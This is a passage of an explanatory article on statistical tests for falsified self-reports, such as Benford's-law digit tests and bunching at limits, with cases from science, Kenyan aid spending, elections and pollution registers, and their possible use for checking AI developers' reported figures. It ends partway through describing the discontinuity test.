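# Statistical tests for falsified self-reports, and their use in checking AI developers' claims

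## What self-reports are and what a statistical test can show about them

A self-report is a figure or statement that an organisation supplies about its own conduct. Much regulation depends on self-reports. A power station tells the environmental agency how much sulphur dioxide it emitted, a carmaker supplies the fuel consumption of a new model, and an aid project sends its donor a list of expenses. The overseer needs a number that only the organisation can easily produce, because the meter is inside the plant and the receipts are in the project's office. But the organisation also has a reason to falsify the number, since a bad one can lead to a fine or a lost contract. Statistical tests for false reports look for traces that invented or altered numbers leave in the data, and they cost far less than sending an inspector to every site.

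Developers of advanced AI models also report on themselves. They publish, or file with regulators, a model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which some laws use as a threshold), its evaluation results, and incidents. Much of this goes unverified. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. It found that training compute was among the topics on which companies reveal least, and that published evaluations often lacked the detail outsiders would need to repeat them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

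In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out that a cryptographic signature on a reported figure proves nobody has changed it since the signing, but the figure may have been untrue from the start. Proper verification requires access to what the figure describes, and much of the technology for doing this with AI does not exist yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used, although physical inspection could often substitute for the missing technology. A test that needs only the reports is therefore attractive.

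### Four ways a figure can mislead

The first possibility is honest error, such as a meter that drifts or a figure entered in kilograms in a column meant for tonnes. Official definitions of misconduct usually exclude such errors. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (2023) notes that the US Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in government-funded health research, excludes "unintended error or differences of opinion".

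Selective reporting means publishing results because they are favourable, without disclosing the choice, and every number published this way can be correct. Medicine has good data on it, since researchers often register in advance which outcomes a trial will measure. The COMPare project examined 67 trials in five leading journals. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026), the trials reported between 25% and 96% of the primary outcomes they had specified, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes without disclosing the change.

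Something similar happens with AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing models for dangerous abilities. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision disclosed what had changed. On a strict reading, 64% of the material changes were not fully disclosed; the figure was 30% if a vague mention counted as disclosure. Changes that weakened a commitment were less likely to be fully disclosed than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52% not fully disclosed, on the strict reading). Neither EU nor Californian rules require developers to list each change, so an incomplete account does not necessarily break them. Selective reporting would produce this difference, but the difference does not establish that anyone chose to hide the weakened commitments.

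A third case is good behaviour that is real but temporary. Suppose a factory runs its filters at full strength during the week when the agency measures its emissions, then turns them down. The reading is accurate, but it doesn't represent the other fifty-one weeks. Examining the reading more closely won't reveal this, so the overseer has to compare the factory's behaviour during the measured week with its behaviour at other times.

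Falsification is reporting a value that the reporter knows to be untrue, or deliberately leaving out one that the rules require. Research-integrity rules use the word more narrowly. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) uses "falsification" for altering real data and "fabrication" for inventing data. Falsification differs from honest error in what the reporter knew, which the figures alone don't show. The direction of the errors is only a hint. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth and lies should favour the liar, but a firm that rechecks only its unfavourable readings will also end up with errors that all point one way, without reporting any number it believed to be false.

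### The logic common to the tests

The tests look at very different things, but they share three steps. The analyst first states a null model, which is the pattern the data should show if the reports were honest. The analyst then measures how far the actual data depart from that pattern. Finally, the analyst calculates the p-value, which is the probability that honest data would depart at least as far by chance. A small p-value makes the null model hard to believe.

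*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) examined a psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues, who had predicted that people in high places behave more kindly. In one experiment with three groups of 15 people, one group climbed onto a theatre stage, one went down into the orchestra pit and one stayed level. Participants then poured hot sauce for someone else to eat. The group averages differed widely, from about 40 to about 86 grams. The standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary within a group, were 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65, and real samples of 15 people rarely have standard deviations this similar.

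- For the null model, Simonsohn assumed three random samples from populations with exactly the same spread. This favours the accused, because true spreads cannot be more alike than identical.
- The measure of departure was the standard deviation of the three standard deviations, 0.54.
- Simonsohn then had a computer draw 100,000 sets of samples under the null model. Only 1.3% of them were as similar as the published ones.

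That result is only suggestive, and Simonsohn treated it that way. He found stronger evidence when he pooled the paper's three experiments, as only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers matched the real one. He then looked for innocent explanations. Other researchers who used comparable tasks reported far more varied spreads, which made it unlikely that the tasks themselves explained the similarity. He also obtained the raw data, which ruled out a misprint and showed that the gaps between the highest and lowest values were also too similar. An institutional inquiry followed, and Sanna resigned.

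A null model can come from simulation, from a mathematical regularity such as Benford's law, which describes the leading digits of many collections of numbers, or from knowledge of the subject. The research blog Data Colada examined an experiment with 13,488 cases in which customers of a US car insurer reported their odometer readings. Most people drive a moderate distance and few drive very little or very much, so honest mileages should cluster around moderate values. Big Think reports that in the data, about as many people had driven 5,000 miles as 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000. This pattern shows that something is wrong with the numbers, but not whether the customers, the insurer or the researchers were responsible.

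The first step, specifying the null model, is usually the weak point, because honest reports will fail the test if the model misdescribes honest data. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, studied tests for whether the groups in a trial are too similar or too different in characteristics such as age and weight before treatment starts. These characteristics are correlated in real people, so groups that match on one by chance will tend to match on others. Proschan and Shaw found that without information about those correlations, it is extremely difficult to prove that a table of baseline data is inconsistent with chance. They offer their own diagnostic as a trigger for further investigation.

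Even a correct rejection of chance may be weak evidence of wrongdoing. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland charged the nurse Jane Bolding with murdering patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, recounts the evidence: 57 cardiac arrests while she was the primary nurse on duty, never more than five for other nurses in comparable periods, and an expert who put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her. The null model was that her patients ran the same risk as everyone else's. Murder would make that false, but so would her looking after the sickest patients. Other courts have been less careful. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, whose case *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) discusses, received a life sentence before a court declared her innocent in 2010.

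A departure from the null model is therefore a reason to look closer. Crone and Green say that an anomaly alone indicates only that misconduct might exist.

### How many flags are right

The false-positive rate and power describe how well a test performs. The false-positive rate is the share of honest reports that the test flags, and power is the probability that it flags a false report. An overseer most wants to know how likely a flagged report is to be false. Calculating this requires both numbers and the base rate, which is the share of false reports among all those tested.

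Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and a test has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, both conventional values. The test flags 40 of the false reports and misses ten. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest reports, or about 48. Only 40 of the roughly 88 flagged reports, about 46%, are false, so an overseer who punished everyone flagged would punish more honest reporters than dishonest ones.

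Now let only 10 of the 1,000 be false. The test catches 8 of them and flags about 50 of the 990 honest reports, so 14% of the flags are right. The test has not changed at all. In general, with base rate *b*, power *w* and false-positive rate *a*, the share of flags that are right is

*bw* / (*bw* + *a*(1 − *b*)).

| False reports per 1,000 | False reports flagged | Honest reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
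|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 50 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 440 | 352 | 28 | 93% |

A flag is weak grounds for concluding that a report is false, but it is a good way to choose which sites to inspect. In the first example, a flag raises the probability that a report is false from 5% to 46%. An inspector who can visit only 88 sites will find 40 false reports among the flagged ones, compared with four or five if the sites are chosen at random. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same arithmetic for a dementia screening test and calls a test useless when 86% of its positives are wrong. That seems too harsh for tests used to check reports, since they can still guide inspections.

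At least one test has done better than 80% and 5% on real clinical data. The scoping review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (2021) collected trials of such tests, including one on data in which a hospital was known to have invented patients. Under some settings, the method flagged that hospital every time, with a false-positive rate of 2%. At those rates, 72% of flags would be right on the 1,000 reports above, of which 50 are false. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. Crone and Green warn that many of these methods were developed from cases already under suspicion and may not work on others. Calculations of power also can't include frauds that nobody has caught.

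The base rate is even harder to estimate. For science, estimates range from about 2%, the share of researchers who admit to misconduct in anonymous surveys, to 44%, the share of 153 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* in which editors with access to patient-level data found false data. These estimates do not strictly conflict, because the first counts researchers and the second counts trials. As the table shows, about a quarter of the same test's flags are correct at the low end of this range and nine-tenths at the high end.

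Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI developers, and the arguments conflict. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, because the organisation that judges whether its systems are safe is also under commercial pressure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) grants that a developer could understate risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentives to mislead are weak, because published reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. However, that record deters false claims only if they are reasonably likely to be discovered later, which is in doubt.

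An overseer can raise the base rate by choosing which reports to test. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected to Colquhoun that scientists do not test hypotheses at random. With the same power and cut-off, the share of positives that are wrong falls from 36% at a base rate of 10% to 5% at a base rate of 55%. An overseer could use the same effect by testing only firms that an employee has complained about, but the complaint has to be independent of the numbers. An analyst who picks a report because its figures look odd, and then tests for that same oddity, counts the same evidence twice. Simonsohn worried about this, and so ran the test again on other papers by Sanna, where the pattern recurred.

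### Many tests at once

The more tests an overseer applies, the more likely it is that at least one will flag an honest report by chance. If an honest report goes through 20 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lotteries also produce unlikely results by chance. A couple in California once won two on the same day, and Green and colleagues cite an estimate of one in 26 trillion for the probability of that. Nobody took it as proof of a rigged draw, because so many people play.

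The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must reach p = 0.0025 instead of 0.05, and the chance of any false flag on an honest report then stays below 5%. The same rule applies across reports. To keep the chance of flagging even one honest report among 1,000 below 5%, the cut-off has to be 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Simonsohn's 15 in 100,000 would not pass. (Another of Sanna's papers, at less than one in 58 billion, would.)

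A stricter cut-off reduces a test's power to detect false reports. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, a test that catches 80% of false reports at the 5% cut-off catches only about 10% at one in 20,000, so the overseer finds about 5 of the 50 false reports. Colquhoun regards Bonferroni as generally too harsh for this reason and prefers the method of Benjamini and Hochberg, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong instead of the chance of making any wrong flag. It ranks all *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest that is no greater than the tolerated share times its rank divided by *m*, and flags that report and all those ranked before it. Limiting the share of wrong flags is probably more sensible for an agency that follows up each flag with a visit and can tolerate some wasted visits, while Bonferroni looks better for one that publishes names.

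Neither correction prevents a single p-value from being misread. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, observes that when applied to one test, both return the p-value unchanged and ignore the base rate.

Requiring two different tests to agree reduces false alarms, whereas counting any flag among many increases them. If the 88 flagged reports from the first example go through a second, independent test of the same quality, it flags 32 of the 40 false ones and two or three of the 48 honest ones, so 93% of the double flags are right. This calculation depends on the tests being independent, and a rounding habit that trips one may well trip the other. Simonsohn checked for this in a second case, a study by the psychologist Dirk Smeesters, in which group averages were too similar and individual scores too evenly spread. In simulated honest data, the two oddities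 had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18, so they counted as nearly separate pieces of evidence, and none of the 100,000 simulations showed both. Smeesters resigned after a university inquiry, having admitted to leaving out data to reach significant results, which he described as common practice in psychology.

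## Digit tests: Benford's law and invented numbers

Digit tests look for traces of invention in the digits of the reported numbers. Most of them take their null model from Benford's law. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this pattern in leading digits in 1881, when he saw that the front pages of logarithm tables, which cover numbers beginning with 1, wore out sooner than the back pages. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938 and checked it on about 20,000 numbers, from the areas of rivers to death rates. Under the law, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

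P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. If all nine digits were equally common, each would begin 11.1% of the numbers.

The formula also works for strings of digits. With 452 in place of *d*, it gives the probability that a number begins with 452, about 0.1%. Adding the probabilities for 12, 22, 32 and so on up to 92 gives the probability that the second digit is a 2, which is 10.9%. The distribution quickly evens out from left to right, and by the fourth place all ten digits are almost equally common.

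| Digit | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
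| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

### Why many numbers follow the law, and which do not

*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) explains the pattern with an investment of $100 that doubles every year. The investment takes twelve months to grow from $100 to $200. Growing from $200 to $300 requires only a 50% gain, which takes seven months, and growing from $900 to $1,000 takes less than two. At $1,000 the first digit is 1 again and the cycle repeats. The value therefore begins with 1 for twelve months of a cycle of just under forty, or 30.1% of the time.

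Equal distances on a logarithmic scale stand for equal percentage changes, and the stretch from 1 to 2 takes up 30.1% of the distance from 1 to 10. Any collection of numbers that spreads fairly evenly over several powers of ten on that scale will roughly follow Benford's law. Multiplication tends to produce such collections, because multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so each further factor spreads the results more widely. Much financial data arises this way, since a typical expense is a price times a quantity. The law also holds whatever the unit, so if the areas of lakes follow it in acres, they also follow it in square metres. Someone can therefore multiply every figure in a list by the same number and leave the pattern intact.

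Many honest datasets do not follow Benford's law. Adult heights in metres nearly all begin with 1 because their range is too narrow. A minimum or maximum also distorts the pattern. Among places with at least 2,500 inhabitants in five US states, only 19% had populations beginning with 1, because the cut-off excludes every place with 1,000 to 1,999 people. Telephone and invoice numbers do not follow the law because people assign them, and shop prices do not because sellers like to end them in 99. Rounding produces extra zeros and fives in the later digits.

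People who ignore these conditions can falsely accuse honest reporters. After the 2020 US presidential election, some people claimed fraud because the first digits of Joe Biden's precinct counts in Chicago and Milwaukee did not fit Benford's law. Precincts there nearly always have between a few dozen and a few thousand votes, so there was no reason to expect a fit.

### The chi-square test

The usual way to compare a list of numbers with the law is the chi-square test. For each digit, the analyst takes the difference between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, squares it and divides by *E*. The statistic is the sum over all nine digits:

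χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*.

Suppose someone invents 300 expense claims and spreads the first digits evenly, so that each digit leads about 33 of them. Benford's law predicts that 90.3 claims will start with 1, so that digit adds (33.3 − 90.3)² / 90.3, or about 36, to the chi-squared statistic. The law predicts that 13.7 will start with 9, which adds another 28. The total for all nine digits is about 120. For numbers that follow the law, the total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the test easily flags this list.

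With 30 claims in the same proportions, each contribution is a tenth as large, so the statistic is about 12 and the test flags nothing. A forger who picked the 30 digits at random, instead of balancing them, would add chance variation and score about 23 on average, so detection at this size is partly luck. The cut-off is also unreliable with so few numbers, because statisticians usually want an expected count of at least five in every category, and for the nines that takes about 110 numbers. An organisation that reports one figure a year will never supply that many, and neither will an AI developer that reports one training-compute figure per model.

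Very long lists cause the opposite problem, because the test flags differences too small to matter. A list of about 6,200 numbers will fail if one percentage point of them moves from the nines to the ones. Analysts of large datasets therefore often use the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the observed and expected shares of the digits. It does not grow with the length of the list, but its cut-offs are rules of thumb that Mark Nigrini, an expert on digit tests in accounting, drew from his own experience with datasets, and they have no known false-positive rate.

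### How people invent numbers

Real people apparently don't spread invented first digits evenly, as the forger in the example did. Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, asked students at the University of Bern to invent regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity changes with another. The coefficients had to look real and support the claim that higher unemployment benefits make unemployment last longer. In two experiments, 23 students supplied ten four-digit coefficients each. The first digits became less frequent from 1 to 9 much as Benford's law predicts, with statistics of 10.6 and 15.3, both below the cut-off. The second digits failed the test in both experiments, with statistics of 27.0 and 23.6 against a cut-off of 16.9, which is higher because a second digit can also be zero.

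In a third experiment, 14 students each invented up to 100 coefficients, enough for Diekmann to test each student separately. The first digits revealed the fabrication by 3 of the 14 students, the second digits by 10, the third by 12 and the fourth by 13. In a 2007 article on these experiments, Diekmann recommended concentrating checks on the later digits.

Detecting 13 out of 14 would be remarkable power, but some of these students supplied only 20 to 26 numbers, too few for a dependable chi-square test. The test also risks false positives. For honest data, Diekmann used coefficients from the *American Journal of Sociology*. In one sample, 30.7% began with 1, almost exactly as the law predicts. A second sample of 1,457 failed the first-digit test (p = 0.007), mainly because too many began with 5, although its second digits passed. Means, standard deviations and correlations from the same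 journal fitted the law much worse, so testing those would have wrongly flagged many honest sociologists. Diekmann did not check the third and fourth digits of honest coefficients, where the students' invented numbers had fitted worst. In a later article, *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, Diekmann and Jann (2010) called it very doubtful that the law can separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

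Last digits can be tested without relying on Benford's law. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, proved that the last digits of counts are evenly distributed under very weak conditions, namely that the counts don't cluster in a very narrow range and few of them are very small (below about 18). Whether a polling station reports 271 or 276 votes for a candidate is then a matter of chance, whatever the district's politics. Their test also uses psychologists' finding that people who try to write random digits favour some digits over others, repeat a digit too seldom and too often follow it with a neighbour. In honest counts, the last two digits should be identical 10% of the time and adjacent 20% of the time (9 and 0 count as neighbours). Beber and Scacco found substantial evidence of manipulation in the Nigerian election of 2003 and the Senegalese election of 2007, both of which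 observers had already criticised.

The last-digit test detects only vote counts that someone made up during tabulation. If officials stuff ballot boxes and then count the papers correctly, the last digits will show no sign of the fraud.

### Aid spending in Kenya

The best-validated field study of digit tests concerns a World Bank project in the dry regions of Kenya, which spent $224 million on things like schools, wells, goats and training courses. Ensminger and Leder-Luis (2025), in *Detecting Corruption*, analysed reports from 11 districts for 2003 to 2009. Their data included 4,339 expenditure entries, ranging from about 1,500 to 9 million Kenyan shillings, and the numbers of men and women who took part in each activity. Getting the reports took two years of negotiation, and the Bank released only about two-thirds of them.

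Two of their ten tests use new methods. The all-digits test pools every place after the first into a single chi-square test. It leaves out the first digit because a forger may be unable to change it or may be careful not to. It also drops zeros and fives, which honest rounding can produce, and rescales the other expected frequencies to add up to 100%. Pooling gave 9,371 digits of expenditure data, which contained too many 2s and 8s and too few 1s and 9s (p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵). The same pattern was even stronger in the participant numbers. It also appears in African censuses, among people who guess their age because they do not know it exactly. Eight of the 11 districts failed on expenditure, and eight on participants.

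A preference among Kenyan shopkeepers for prices with 2s and 8s in them is unlikely to explain the pattern. Ensminger and Leder-Luis simulated one by putting a 2 or an 8 into a fifth of all prices, multiplying by quantities and adding up the receipts, and the totals still followed Benford's law. Repeated entries are harder to rule out as an innocent explanation. The test treats every digit as a separate observation, so a standard cost that an office honestly reports twenty times would count as twenty pieces of evidence. In Baringo district, nearly half the entries repeated another entry exactly.

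The padding test checks whether the errors were profitable. Changing a 2 to an 8 in the ten-thousands place adds 60,000 shillings, about $900 at the time, but the same change in the last place adds only six. The test therefore compares the average digit in each place, counted from the right, with the average that Benford's law predicts. Because the law's predictions depend on a digit's place counted from the left, the test takes the lengths of the numbers into account. In the ten-thousands place, the Kenyan average was higher than in any of 100,000 simulated honest datasets, and eight districts failed the test individually. The excess was especially clear in 2007, a presidential election year, and people interviewed about the project often said that its money had gone into the campaign.

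This is better evidence of intent than an odd pattern of digits alone, but it is not proof, since selective rechecking can also push honest errors in one direction. Ensminger and Leder-Luis also suggest that the forgers used low digits in the low-value places to balance the high digits elsewhere. This is conjecture, because none of the three lowest-value places departs significantly from the prediction.

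Some of the other tests exploit the way people invent numbers when they expect no check. Project staff could claim 100 shillings a day in food for each trainee, and nobody could easily verify two years later who had attended a course in a remote village. Ensminger and Leder-Luis suspected that officers chose a round total of trainees and then split it into men and women. The digits did look far more invented where the two numbers added up to a multiple of ten. Combining data can also hide invented numbers, because different people favour different digits and their habits cancel out in the total. The 11 districts' combined data passed the plain first-digit test (p = 0.089), but seven of the districts failed it on their own.

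The study ran ten tests, so it set the significance cut-off for each at 0.005. The districts failed between three and eight of the tests, and 5.7 on average.

This study is unusual because the World Bank had sent in forensic auditors after an outside complaint. Over two years they examined 28,000 transactions from seven districts, checked receipts against cashbooks, bank statements and vehicle logs, and interviewed suppliers. They classed 49% of the transactions as suspected fraud and another 17% as questionable. Only five of the seven districts are among the 11 in the digit study.

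| District | Digit tests failed (of 10) | Transactions the auditors found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Wajir | 7 | 75% |
| Isiolo | 6 | 74% |
| Samburu | 6 | 68% |
| Garissa | 6 | 62% |
| Tana River | 3 | 44% |

Ensminger and Leder-Luis report a correlation of 0.928 between the two columns, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.255 to 0.995, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect. Much of the correlation depends on Tana River. Without that district, it drops to about 0.6, which can't be distinguished from chance with only four districts. The audit suggests that digit tests can rank districts by how bad they are. A more serious limitation is that none of the five districts was clean, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often the tests would flag an honest one.

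The only evidence on false positives comes from simulations in the study's appendix, *Qualitative Findings from the Arid Lands Project*. Three simulated districts were honest. In the other three, an official altered between 10% and 50% of the entries by inserting one of two favourite digits, which is the kind of forgery the all-digits test detects best. The test wrongly flagged an honest district in 2 of 75 trials, a low rate but higher than the cut-off of 0.002 would suggest. Its power depended on the number of false entries. It caught almost no forgers with 100 entries per district, and became fairly dependable once about 250 entries were false.

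The appendix also applies the all-digits test to a World Bank survey of businesses in 154 countries. Sales and staff figures tended to fail the test more often in countries with worse corruption (a correlation of about −0.3 with an index of how well countries control corruption). But these firms gained nothing by lying to a survey, and guesswork and poor bookkeeping would produce the same result.

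The Kenyan government agreed to repay $3.8 million, and the Bank did not renew the project. Nobody went to prison, and the government promoted several of the senior staff.

### The dispute over elections

Political scientists have applied Benford's law to elections, mostly using second digits, because precinct vote counts cover too narrow a range for first digits to follow the law. If the law holds, the average second digit is 4.187. Deckert and colleagues tested how well departures from this value identify fraud and concluded that the method was about as accurate as a coin toss.

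They simulated elections with two candidates and 1,000 districts, in which each voter chose the candidate whose views were closer to their own. To simulate fraud, they moved up to 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. With districts of varying size, the test flagged 57 of 170 candidates' tallies from honest elections and 68 of 170 from rigged ones, a false-positive rate of 34% and a power of 40%. A flag would therefore raise a 5% probability of fraud to about 6%, by the formula in the previous section. With districts of equal size, the test flagged honest tallies more often than rigged ones.

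They also looked at real elections where other evidence had already shown what happened. In Ukraine's presidential runoff of November 2004, officials added more than a million votes for Viktor Yanukovich. The Supreme Court annulled the result, and the same candidates met again in December under close observation. Across 755 counties, the average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in the rigged vote and 4.39 in the clean one, which put the clean vote further from Benford's law. The difference is small, since chance alone moves an average of 755 digits by about 0.1, but a useful test should have picked out the November vote. In the region of Donetsk in 2007, officials moved so many ballots from Yanukovich's party to the allied Socialists that up to 80% of the Socialist votes were false. The Socialist average was 4.08, closer to the law than the 3.66 for Yanukovich's party, which had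 lost only a small part of its total.

Deckert and colleagues give an ordinary explanation for the 3.66 average in a footnote. In precincts where Yanukovich's party won between 100 and 1,000 votes, its average second digit was 4.43. Where it won more than 1,000, the average was 1.00, presumably because most of those totals were not far above 1,000. The overall average reflected how the authorities had drawn the precincts.

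Walter Mebane, who had introduced the second-digit test to elections, replied in the same journal with *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (Mebane 2011). He considers the simulation irrelevant. He argues that the test was bound to fail because the simulation draws its random components from bell curves, and numbers drawn that way generally don't have second digits that follow Benford's law. He adds that nobody has shown that real elections resemble the simulation. He also objects that Deckert and colleagues used county totals and simulated precincts of up to 20,000 voters, when he had developed the test for real precincts, which are never that large.

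He agrees with their main point, however, that a mean different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly in 2000 and 2004, and no reasonable person thinks that massive fraud went unnoticed there. In his view, the expected digits depend on the political situation, for example on how many people vote tactically, and analysts should look for departures from the digits expected in that situation. He calls it an open question whether this can work.

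His criticism of the simulation seems right. But the objection about county totals does not apply to the Donetsk results, which came from precincts. And the test's main attraction was that it required only the counts, which is no longer true if it first needs a model of how people would have voted in an honest election. Mebane has more convincing evidence from round numbers. He and Kirill Kalinin found that Russian precincts reported too many totals ending in 0 or 5, and too many turnouts of exactly 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. They explain the round figures as a way for regional governors to signal loyalty to Moscow.

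### The dispute over toxic emissions

American factories report the toxic chemicals they release to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Two studies that tested these reports against Benford's law seem to contradict each other.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, examined factories' reports of their air emissions one chemical at a time. To check whether Benford's law should apply, they first looked at concentrations that the Environmental Protection Agency's own monitors had measured. Where small first digits were the most common in those measurements, they expected the same in the factories' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit this pattern, and De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that the factories were not reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals.

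Osiecki and colleagues, in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024), found that the reports conformed to the law. They tested the total releases of all chemicals to air, water and land from each of 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters. Because chi-square tests flag trivial differences in samples this large, they relied on other measures, including the mean absolute deviation. For first digits this was 0.00345, or about a third of a percentage point per digit, which counts as close conformity under Nigrini's usual limit of 0.006. (The article prints the limit as 0.0006, probably a misprint, since its own result would fail that limit.) They concluded that the result validates the register and indicates no widespread error or manipulation.

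Both results can be correct. A few hundred invented lead figures would disappear in a total over hundreds of chemicals, just as the habits of individual Kenyan districts did in the national total. The lead reports may also have changed. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used Benford's law to follow them over time and concluded that they had become more accurate.

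"Validates" is too strong a word, though. If every factory in the country reported half of what it released, the digits would conform just as well, because the law holds in any unit. The test therefore cannot detect under-reporting by a constant factor, and under-reporting is what a regulator most fears from a pollution register. The anomalies for lead and nitric acid do not prove lying either. According to the National Academies, factories may calculate their releases instead of measuring them, for instance by subtracting the amount of a chemical in their products from the amount they bought. If many plants share a crude formula, it could disturb the digits without anyone intending to deceive.

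In *Applicability of Benford's Law to Compliance Assessment of Self-Reported Wastewater Treatment Plant Discharge Data* (2017), Beiglou, Gibbs and colleagues tested three years of reported discharges from plants in one US state against Benford's law. They judged that the law alone may be unreliable for detecting mishandled data on a particular pollutant at a particular plant, but that it may help regulators decide which types of plant and pollutant to look at first. This conclusion probably applies to the register as well.

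### Falsifiers who know the test

All of this applies to forgers who invent numbers in their heads. A forger can instead use software to generate amounts that follow Benford's law, by drawing a random number between, say, 3 and 7 and raising 10 to that power. A draw of 4.37 gives 23,442. A spreadsheet can produce a thousand such amounts in seconds, and they will pass the first-digit test and the all-digits test about as often as honest data. Beber and Scacco acknowledge that their last-digit test has the same limit, since it detects numbers that officials made up without an algorithm.

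Ensminger and Leder-Luis think readers need not worry about this. They argue that conforming totals are of little use to an embezzler unless the dated receipts, cashbooks, vehicle logs and bank statements match them, which would take coordination across a whole organisation. Everyone told to fake the data could expose the leadership, and would also be tempted to add something for themselves, which would spoil the pattern.

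That is persuasive for a project with dozens of officers in 11 remote districts, but much less so where one office compiles the figures and no outsider sees the records behind them. Even in Kenya, a forger could have added 20% to every genuine bill more easily than invented new numbers. This would leave the Benford pattern unchanged. The padding test would also find nothing, since it looks for too many high digits and a constant mark-up doesn't create any. The embezzlers would still have needed matching receipts, but the protection then comes from the receipts and from somebody who checks them.

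Publishing a digit test therefore probably makes it less useful to an overseer, but it would still catch some falsified reports, because many people falsify carelessly. One report from Tana River listed eight training courses that ran at the same time for three weeks, though the district had too few vehicles and trainers for eight. The report gave three of them exactly the same cost, 245,392 shillings. Food for the largest course, with 172 trainees at 100 shillings a day, should have cost about 360,000 shillings, more than the district claimed for any of the eight.

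## Reports that cluster just inside a limit

Many rules reward people for reporting a figure inside a limit. Suppose an official earns credit for every day on which a city's pollution index is 100 or less. The official then has a strong reason to report a 101 as 100. Reporting a 140 as 100 would earn the same credit, but residents might see the pollution and object. If officials often lower the readings that narrowly miss the limit, the reports will contain too many values just inside it and too few just outside it. The null model is that the number of days changes gradually from one index value to the next, because nothing about the weather changes at 100.

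### Blue-sky days

China began publishing a daily air pollution index for its large cities in 2000. Each city measured coarse particulates (particles up to ten micrometres across), sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, and averaged the readings over 24 hours and over its monitoring stations. It then converted each average to a scale from 0 to 500 and reported the highest of the three. A day at 100 or below counted as a "blue-sky day". City governments supplied these figures, and the central government used them to judge city officials.

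Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the scoring rule for 2006 to 2010. If *p* is the share of blue-sky days in a year, the city received

points = 20 × (*p* − 30%) / 55%,

with no points below 30% and all 20 points above 85%. Each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. A city with 300 of them scored 19.0, and 11 more would have given it full marks. Blue-sky days also counted towards a national award for "model cities", which from 2003 required a share of 80% and from 2007 a share of 85%.

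### The discontinuity test

The number of days may rise or fall across the limit even when reports are honest, so comparing the totals on either side is not enough. The usual test, from McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007), has three steps.

1. The analyst draws a histogram with narrow bins and places the limit on the boundary between two of them, so that no bin mixes values from both sides.
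2. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the heights of the bars, separately on each side. The height of the curve at any point comes from a straight line through the nearby bars, with the nearest bars counting most. A setting called the bandwidth determines how far "nearby" reaches.
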